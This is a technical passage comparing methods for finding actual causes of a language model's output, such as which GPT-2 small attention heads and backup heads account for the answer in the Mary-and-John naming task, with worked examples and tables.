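Reyd and colleagues give up completeness for speed. Their program needs a test of whether an intervention prevents the event, and a score for how close the intervention came to preventing it. It starts by changing one variable at a time and keeps the best-scoring interventions, up to a fixed number called the beam size. It extends each of these with one more variable, which it either changes or holds at its actual value, and repeats. When an intervention prevents the event, the program records the changed variables as a cause and the held ones as the witness, and stops extending that intervention.

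In the rock-throwing story, the program scores an intervention by how few variables are on. None of the four possible single changes saves the bottle. The program keeps three of these changes, generates 18 extensions of them, and finds that the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock is still made to miss.

Testing an intervention in a language model takes one forward pass, and the margin looks like a natural score for a beam search. With a beam of 100, each round over GPT-2 small's heads takes about 28,600 passes, which is feasible. Each round over the neurons at a single token position takes about 7.4 million.

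But the margin is a poor guide when one cause preempts another. In the network where Q is a backup for P, zeroing P leaves Mary's margin at 2, just as zeroing an idle component does. A program that can keep only a hundred of a thousand interventions tied at that margin will probably drop P before it tries zeroing P with Q held fixed. Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that the score has to be designed for each problem and offer no general method for doing so.

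They also prove that the search can be split up without losing any causes. The program first searches only the variables that feed the outcome directly, then replaces the ones it finds with the variables that feed them, keeping the witness fixed. This saves much work when each variable has few inputs. In a transformer, the residual stream connects nearly every component to all later ones, so all 144 heads feed the output directly. An exhaustive first step with one alternative value per head would cover 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, about 2 × 10⁴³.

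### From "some witness works" to an average

Urbaniak and colleagues draw candidates and witnesses at random and ask how often and how strongly the outcome depends on a candidate, instead of whether some witness reveals that it does. They call the result probabilistic causal impact.

The table shows what difference this makes for the bank that rejected Alice without checking her credit. It gives the result of each change with and without the witness that she did not fail a credit check.

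| Change | No witness | Witness held |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | rejected | approved |
| Credit | rejected | rejected |
| Sex and credit | approved | approved |

Under the 2015 definition, one "approved" in the first row is enough to make her sex a cause. A simple average over the two columns gives her sex a score of 1/2 and her credit 0. If we also draw the joint change, her sex is changed in four of the six cells, three of which are "approved", while her credit is changed in four, two of which are "approved". Credit now scores 1/2, although it isn't part of any cause, because the average has no counterpart to AC3. The analyst chooses the range of set sizes. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking changes as larger sets are included, and note that single changes are easier to explain. Their full score also depends on whether the outcome persists when the candidate is set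 to its actual value.

In a second version of the story, the bank follows its policy only some of the time. It checks 20% of women and 90% of men, approves 5% of men who fail, and rejects 10% of women who pass. Without a witness, changing Alice's sex gets her the loan with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and changing her credit gets it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. So a method without witnesses ranks her credit first. If we hold "did not fail a check" fixed, changing her sex gets her the loan whenever the bank checks her, which happens with probability 0.9, and the probability for credit is still 0.18. Averaging the two settings equally gives 0.47 for sex and 0.18 for credit.

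An average also scores the neuron better than a degree of responsibility does. In the network with twenty heads, suppose we zero each of the other components with probability one half. The strongest head then determines the answer in about one draw in ten, and the neuron in about one in 300. Their scores therefore differ by a factor of roughly 30, close to the factor of 25 between their contributions.

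### When the average loses a witness

The same averaging can also give a real cause a low score. In the backup network, where P and Q feed an MLP, zeroing P flips the answer only if we hold Q fixed and let the MLP change. Only one of the four possible witnesses (neither, Q, the MLP, or both) works, so P scores 1/4.

Suppose a head has eight backups that must be held and acts through ten later components that must stay free. If we toss a fair coin to decide whether to hold each of the eighteen, the right combination comes up once in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 samples on average. A thousand samples have about a 0.4% chance of including it. Taking more samples would raise that chance, but even the exact average over all combinations would shrink the head's effect by a factor of 262,144.

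Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge both risks, and say that in the worst case sampling takes as much computation as listing every witness. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause, but a positive score of four millionths would fall below any practical cut-off. In their benchmark, adding variables to a working witness never stopped it from working, so the program could concentrate on small witnesses. This isn't true of components that act through others, because holding the ones in between fixed blocks the effect.

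In that benchmark, an exact search timed out at 17 variables. The sampling method could handle somewhere between 73 and 145 variables within an hour on inexpensive hardware, and its rate of correct attributions was still 0.85 at 89 variables. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which puts it at the upper end of that range without counting its MLPs.

### Learning which heads to remove

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the averaging to language models, as in their measurements on the name movers. Their witness-integrated set effect is the average fall in the margin over many patched sets of heads and many sets of pinned later heads. Estimating it by sampling directly takes too many runs on a large model, so their program, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth sampling.

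Every head starts with the same chance of selection. At each step, the program draws several sets, measures their effects, and uses gradients to raise the chances of heads that made the effect larger. In GPT-2 small, the sets shrink during training from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Early on, a primary head and its backup can fall into the same set, so the program can measure their joint effect. The smaller sets then distinguish between the individual heads. The program ranks heads by their gradients over the whole run, after normalizing the gradients at each step and capping unusually large values.

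The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of heads. On the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching each head separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than patching.

They tested the rankings on five tasks in each of three models. *Removal* is the task performance lost when the top-ranked heads are patched, as a share of the loss from patching every head. *Faithfulness* is how much performance remains when only the top-ranked heads are left intact. *Specificity* is removal minus the average damage to the other tasks. Each score is an average over circuit sizes that gives small circuits more weight.

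| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Learned, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, another learned method | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The default performs about as well as patching heads one at a time, and its worst-case specificity is better, at 0.21 against 0.12. The top row takes the best of 24 to 76 settings for each model and task, chosen by the same scores that the table reports, so some of its lead must come from that choice. On a separate public benchmark of twelve model-task pairs, a single run without tuning beat exact patching of single components on all three measures.

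None of the three defaults pins any witnesses, so the method's advantage over gradient estimates comes from measuring effects directly and on whole sets, not from the idea taken from actual causation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also estimated the effect of pinning by fitting a statistical model to all their training runs. The table compares pinning every later head outside the patched set with pinning none. Each figure is the estimated change divided by its uncertainty.

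| Measure | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Faithfulness | −0.6 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Specificity | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.5 |

The drops in GPT-2 and Llama are smaller than their uncertainty, so they are weak evidence of harm. Qwen3 has the clearest losses, but it is also the only model where pinning helped at all. Its settings with pinned witnesses had the best specificity on all five tasks.

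The scoring, which rewards finding the backups, is only part of the reason. Another part is that sampling sets already has some of the same effect as using witnesses, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out. If a primary head and its backup are both in the patched set, the backup can't compensate, whether or not anything is pinned.

A third reason, which they don't discuss, is probably that pinning every later head also removes the effects of heads that work through later heads. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads matter because they steer the name movers away from John. If the name movers are pinned, replacing the S-inhibition heads changes almost nothing, and if the name movers are in the patched set, their outputs are fixed anyway. So a ranking trained this way will tend to put the S-inhibition heads near the bottom, although removing the four of them reduces the margin about as much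 as removing all eleven primary and backup name movers. This could also explain the pattern in Qwen3, if the heads that write the answer are specific to one task and the earlier heads that steer them serve several tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen3 has many backup heads with more than one function, but they tested neither explanation.

The 2015 definition would avoid the problem because it allows a different witness for each candidate. The backup heads would be held fixed when the candidate is a name mover, and nothing would be held fixed when it is an S-inhibition head. JuntaLearner instead holds fixed a random selection of the later heads, and the share it selects is the same for every candidate. It also averages over a task's prompts, so a head that caused the answer on one prompt in fifty would rank low even with the right witnesses.

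## Causal verdicts compared with measured interactions

Averaging over witnesses replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. One could go further and report no causes at all, only measuring how much each component's effect depends on the others. Comparing the six cases makes it easier to see what either approach would lose.

### The six cases side by side

The table uses the simplest worked version of each case. The gradient estimate is the slope at the candidate's actual value times the size of the change to zero.

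| Candidate | What ran | But-for test | 2005 definition | 2015 definition | Gradient estimate | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head P, with Q as its backup | P added 3, Q added nothing | no | yes | yes, with Q held at 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Head before an eraser (event: "the logit is at least 7.5") | Head added 1.0, eraser took away 0.7 | no | yes | yes, with the eraser held | 0.3 | 1.0 |
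| One of ten weak heads | All ten added 0.4 | no | yes | only in a set of five | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Known-name feature | It silenced "can't answer" | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| One of two heads feeding a saturated MLP | Both wrote 3, the MLP passed on 3 | no | yes | only as a pair | 0 | 0 |
| Negative cashflow in the loan decision | It kept unsecured exposure at "no" | no | yes | yes, with exposure held | none, since the feature is on or off | flips the decision |

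Every candidate is a cause under the 2005 definition, but so is nearly every neuron in a large network. The but-for test finds only the known-name feature, which the gradient and the direct contribution both put at 0. (A backward pass treats a feature sitting exactly at zero, as "can't answer" does here, as switched off.)

In all six cases, the effects of separate changes don't add up to the effect of making the changes together. Zeroing P or Q alone doesn't lower Mary's score, but zeroing both lowers it by 3. Zeroing the known-name feature lowers the margin for "Basketball" by 6 points, but not if we also hold "can't answer" at zero. The ten heads count as one of these cases only if the event being explained is the answer rather than the margin, because their effects on the margin add exactly.

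The cases differ in what happened to the rival route to the output. P stopped Q from writing, and negative cashflow stopped the exposure that would have kept the loan risky. The ten weak heads ran in parallel, as did the two heads feeding the saturated MLP. The eraser removes part of what the head adds, and the "can't answer" feature leads to a different output, so neither is a rival route.

### Better tests of dependence

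Mueller thinks researchers should keep defining causes by what the output depends on, and test that dependence in more ways. He sees problems with the alternatives he considers. Theories based on regular succession reduce to correlation. Theories based on rules of inference handle overdetermination better than they used to, but he doubts that experiments could distinguish the causes they identify from strong correlations. Another theory identifies causation with the transfer of a conserved quantity. That might suit recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step, but it is unclear what the quantity would be in a transformer. A fourth theory requires a cause to shorten the description of the output, but a variable can do that without having helped to produce the output.

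He also points out that people often turned to such theories because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in fields like medicine, a problem that doesn't arise in a network.

He recommends injecting activations as well as ablating them, intervening on sets of components, probably with a greedy search, and using varied data. Suppose one neuron detects geography terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names. The two neurons may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but they would behave differently on other texts. He also suggests building toy networks with known preemption and overdetermination so that researchers could test their methods on them.

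These tests are less informative about a single output. If both neurons were active on this prompt and either was enough to produce the output, other prompts can show that the neurons have different functions, but both still contributed here. Removing heads P and Q together doesn't show whether Q was an inactive backup or contributed as much as P. A greedy search may never test the pair, since zeroing either head alone has no effect.

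Mueller disagrees with those who would accept missing a few components to keep the search manageable, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. He doesn't show which kinds, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that the missing components resemble the ones found.

He replies to the objection that causes in a network come in degrees by arguing that strong effects can still vanish along a chain, and that overdetermined components remain hard to find one at a time. The second point is right about the two heads feeding the saturated MLP, since zeroing either one does not change the margin at all. It is less convincing for the ten weak heads, which anyone measuring margins would find.

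### What a patching score contains

Vaidvanathan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Mueller, worked out what the usual score for a component measures. Let $a$ be the original prompt, $a'$ the altered one, $M$ the component and $Y$ the margin. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the margin on the original prompt when the component has its output from the altered one. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))}_{\text{patching score}} = \underbrace{Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')}_{\text{own effect}} + \text{interaction}$$

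The patching score (the natural indirect effect in the paper) comes from noising, and the own effect (the pure indirect effect) comes from denoising. The interaction is the difference between them, so it measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network switches from the altered prompt to the original.

Head P feeds the saturated MLP. The margin is 2 on the original prompt and −1 on an altered prompt where neither head writes anything. Restoring P's output on the altered prompt raises the margin to 2, so P's own effect is 3. Removing P from the original run leaves the margin at 2, so its patching score is 0 and the interaction is 0 − 3 = −3.

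They measured these quantities in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts, in which the altered prompt had three unrelated names.

| Head | Role | Own effect | Interaction | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 | −0.44 | 0.38 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
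| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Head 9.9 has the largest own effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest patching score. Head 9.6 ranks second by own effect but 142nd by patching score, and replacing its output raises Mary's margin. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 have almost no effect by themselves but a large effect when the rest of the network is processing the original prompt.

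These are averages, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads the standard deviation of the own effect across prompts is larger than its mean. But the equation applies to a single pair of prompts, so an analyst can compute the terms for the output being explained. Two of the four runs are the same for every component.

The interaction can't exceed the product of three things: how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. It is zero if the later computation is linear over that range. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, and in 99 of 129 such programs the interactions were essentially zero for every component. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without being tested on backup components.

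### Three ways to remove the interaction

In GPT-2 small, nine heads detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. These are the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and all nine are in the top 26 by patching score. Ranking heads by their own effect instead, to avoid any distortion from the interaction, leaves only one of the nine in the top 26. The altered prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads there gives the later heads little information they can use.

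One could also choose an altered prompt closer to the original, since the interaction shrinks as the prompts become more alike. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped only the two names, the rank correlation between patching scores and own effects rose from 0.509 to 0.919. But all four induction heads fell out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second. These heads presumably behave similarly on both prompts, since both now contain a repeated name.

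The remaining remedy is to patch whole groups, so that a head and its backup go together. The scores then include interactions between the members of the group. For two components this cross-interaction is

$$\text{cross-interaction}(A, B) = \text{drop}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{drop}(A) - \text{drop}(B)$$

where a drop is the fall in the margin after patching. A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone. For larger groups, every subset of two or more members can have its own term, and listing them all for the 26 heads of the circuit would take about 67 million runs.

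The interaction terms can be large. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is patched, so whether they help Mary depends on the state of the circuit.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to remove them. They find that the size and sign of these interactions are fairly consistent within groups of heads that do the same job. Even so, one can't tell from the sign which heads are backups. All four of the backups that behave most like name movers have negative interactions, as one would expect from heads whose job others can do. But three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present.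 The effect of head 10.2, whose interaction was only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. They had to remove the name movers first to discover this, as in conditional co-ablation.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic effects

Another approach divides an effect into parts by how the components share it. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, starts with the causal power of a set of variables, defined as the largest difference that setting them can make to the average outcome. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the power of two variables separately and $m_{12}$ their power together. Then

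$$\text{redundant} = \min(m_1, m_2), \qquad \text{unique}_i = m_i - \text{redundant}, \qquad \text{synergistic} = m_{12} - \max(m_1, m_2)$$

In one demonstration, Jansma appended words to openings such as "this movie is" and measured the score from a small language model trained to judge sentiment. The effect of "horribly bad" was largely redundant, because each word is negative by itself. The effect of "really bad" was mostly unique to "bad". "Not bad" had strong positive synergy and some negative redundancy, because the model treats "not" as negative too.

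The split between redundancy and synergy depends on how often the other variables are on. Suppose each of two arsonists drops a match with probability $p$, and either match is enough for a fire. Controlling one match makes a difference only if the other arsonist does nothing, so $m_1 = m_2 = 1 - p$, while $m_{12} = 1$. The redundant part is $1 - p$ and the synergistic part is $p$. If matches are rare, the power is almost all redundant. On the day both matches fell, $p$ is effectively 1. Preventing the fire then requires changing both, so this standard example of redundant causes comes out as purely synergistic.

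Jansma intends the main method for average effects but sketches a variant for single outcomes. The variant returns the smallest sets of variables that would switch an outcome on. In the fire example, each match is such a set, and in a vote among three people, each pair of voters is one. These sets are sufficient for the outcome, as abductive explanations are. Billy's throw would also qualify, since it breaks the bottle when Suzy does nothing.

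The number of parts is 4 for two variables, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Jansma puts the practical limit at around five variables, partly because nobody could interpret the parts beyond that. One could still use the method on a few groups of heads, such as the name movers, their backups and the S-inhibition heads.

### Causes measured in bits

The account by Albantakis and colleagues does apply to single occasions. It treats all states of a component's direct inputs as equally likely beforehand, and asks how much more probable a candidate cause becomes once we know that the effect happened:

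$$\text{strength} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{cause} \mid \text{effect})}{P(\text{cause})}$$

In the forest fire, learning of the fire raises the probability that A dropped a match from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives 0.415 bits. If the fire instead needs both matches, learning of it raises the probability that both were dropped from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 bits. When the effect consists of several variables, a further condition is that they make the cause more probable together than they would separately.

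They also require an event to have only one cause. In the forest fire, the two matches tie, so the cause is one match or the other, and the theory doesn't determine which. For a component that fires when at least $k$ of its equal inputs are on, they prove that the cause is a set of exactly $k$ active inputs. If we treat the ten weak heads as simply on or off, Mary wins when at least six are on, so the cause is one of 210 sets of six. If each head were independently on half the time, six or more would be on 37.7% of the time, so the strength is $\log_2(1/0.377)$, or about 1.41 bits. The 2015 definition gives sets of five instead, because turning off five heads is enough to change the answer, whereas six must be on to guarantee it.

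This account can distinguish an inactive backup from an equal contributor because it starts from the actual states of the direct inputs. The bottle's direct inputs are Suzy's throw and Billy's hit. Billy's hit is off, which makes the shattering less likely, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's hit is not.

The account is hard to extend beyond one step. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet handle some questions about chains with several paths, and the residual stream gives nearly every component several paths to the output. The account also gives every state of the inputs equal weight, though most combinations of states of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would never occur on real text. The analyst must also decide which inputs to fix as background. In the story of the prisoner whom C shoots, A's loading of B's gun has an effect on the death if we leave B's choice open but none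 if we fix it, though C is the cause of the death in either case.

### The same numbers from different causes

The best argument for causal verdicts is that an interaction term doesn't show which route produced the output. In the table, each match or throw is a component, and the altered run has neither.

| Measure | Fire: match A, match B | Bottle: Suzy, Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Own effect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
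| Patching score | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Interaction with everything else | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cross-interaction | +1 | +1 |
| Redundant, unique, synergistic | $1-p$, 0, $p$ | $1-p$, 0, $p$ |
| 2015 definition | the pair | Suzy alone |

Billy's own effect is 1 because his rock breaks the bottle when Suzy doesn't throw. An attention head could likewise get credit for supplying its output to a backup component that did not use that output on the actual run.

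Someone who prefers measurements can reply that the numbers match only because nobody measured Billy's hit. If we hold the hit at its actual value, "no", removing Suzy's throw lowers $Y$ by 1 and removing Billy's changes nothing. These path-specific effects carry the same information as the verdict. This is a good reply, and it narrows the disagreement, because an analyst who holds the hit fixed can report either a number or a cause. But no interaction score includes that step, while the 2015 definition requires her to look for variables to hold at their actual values.

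Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the ending should be above 32. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the margin in favour of valid endings by 0.374, ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is +0.216, the amount by which the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops. Layers 2 and 3 also had a positive cross-interaction, +0.134, and they conclude that layer 2 partly compensates for layers 1 and 3.

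A cross-interaction between two layers is symmetric, so it can't show which one compensates for the other, or whether either does. Layer 2 runs before layer 3 and can't react to its removal, but layer 3 may write more when layer 2 is missing. Alternatively, the two may overlap on every run because a later component saturates. Ablating layer 2 while holding layer 3 at its actual output would help distinguish these explanations, because the interaction would remain if the layers only overlap and shrink if layer 3 had been reacting.

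The approaches also answer different questions about the same component.

| Approach | Question |
|---|---|
| But-for test, patching score | Would the output change without this component, once the rest of the network reacts? |
| Own effect | What does the component's actual output do when the rest of the network is processing another prompt? |
| Interaction | How much does the component's effect depend on the state of the others? |
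| Removing sets | What must someone remove to change the output? |
| Redundant, unique and synergistic parts | How do a few components share control over an outcome, on average? |
| Strength in bits | Which direct inputs, in their actual states, best account for this one? |
| 2015 definition | Does the output depend on the component if some of the others stay as they were? |

The answers can differ widely, as they do for head 9.6. Replacing its output raises Mary's margin by 0.47 on average, although its own effect is 1.09 in Mary's favour. An engineer who wants GPT-2 small to choose Mary more firmly might therefore remove the head, but an analyst who wants to know which heads write her name should keep it on the list.
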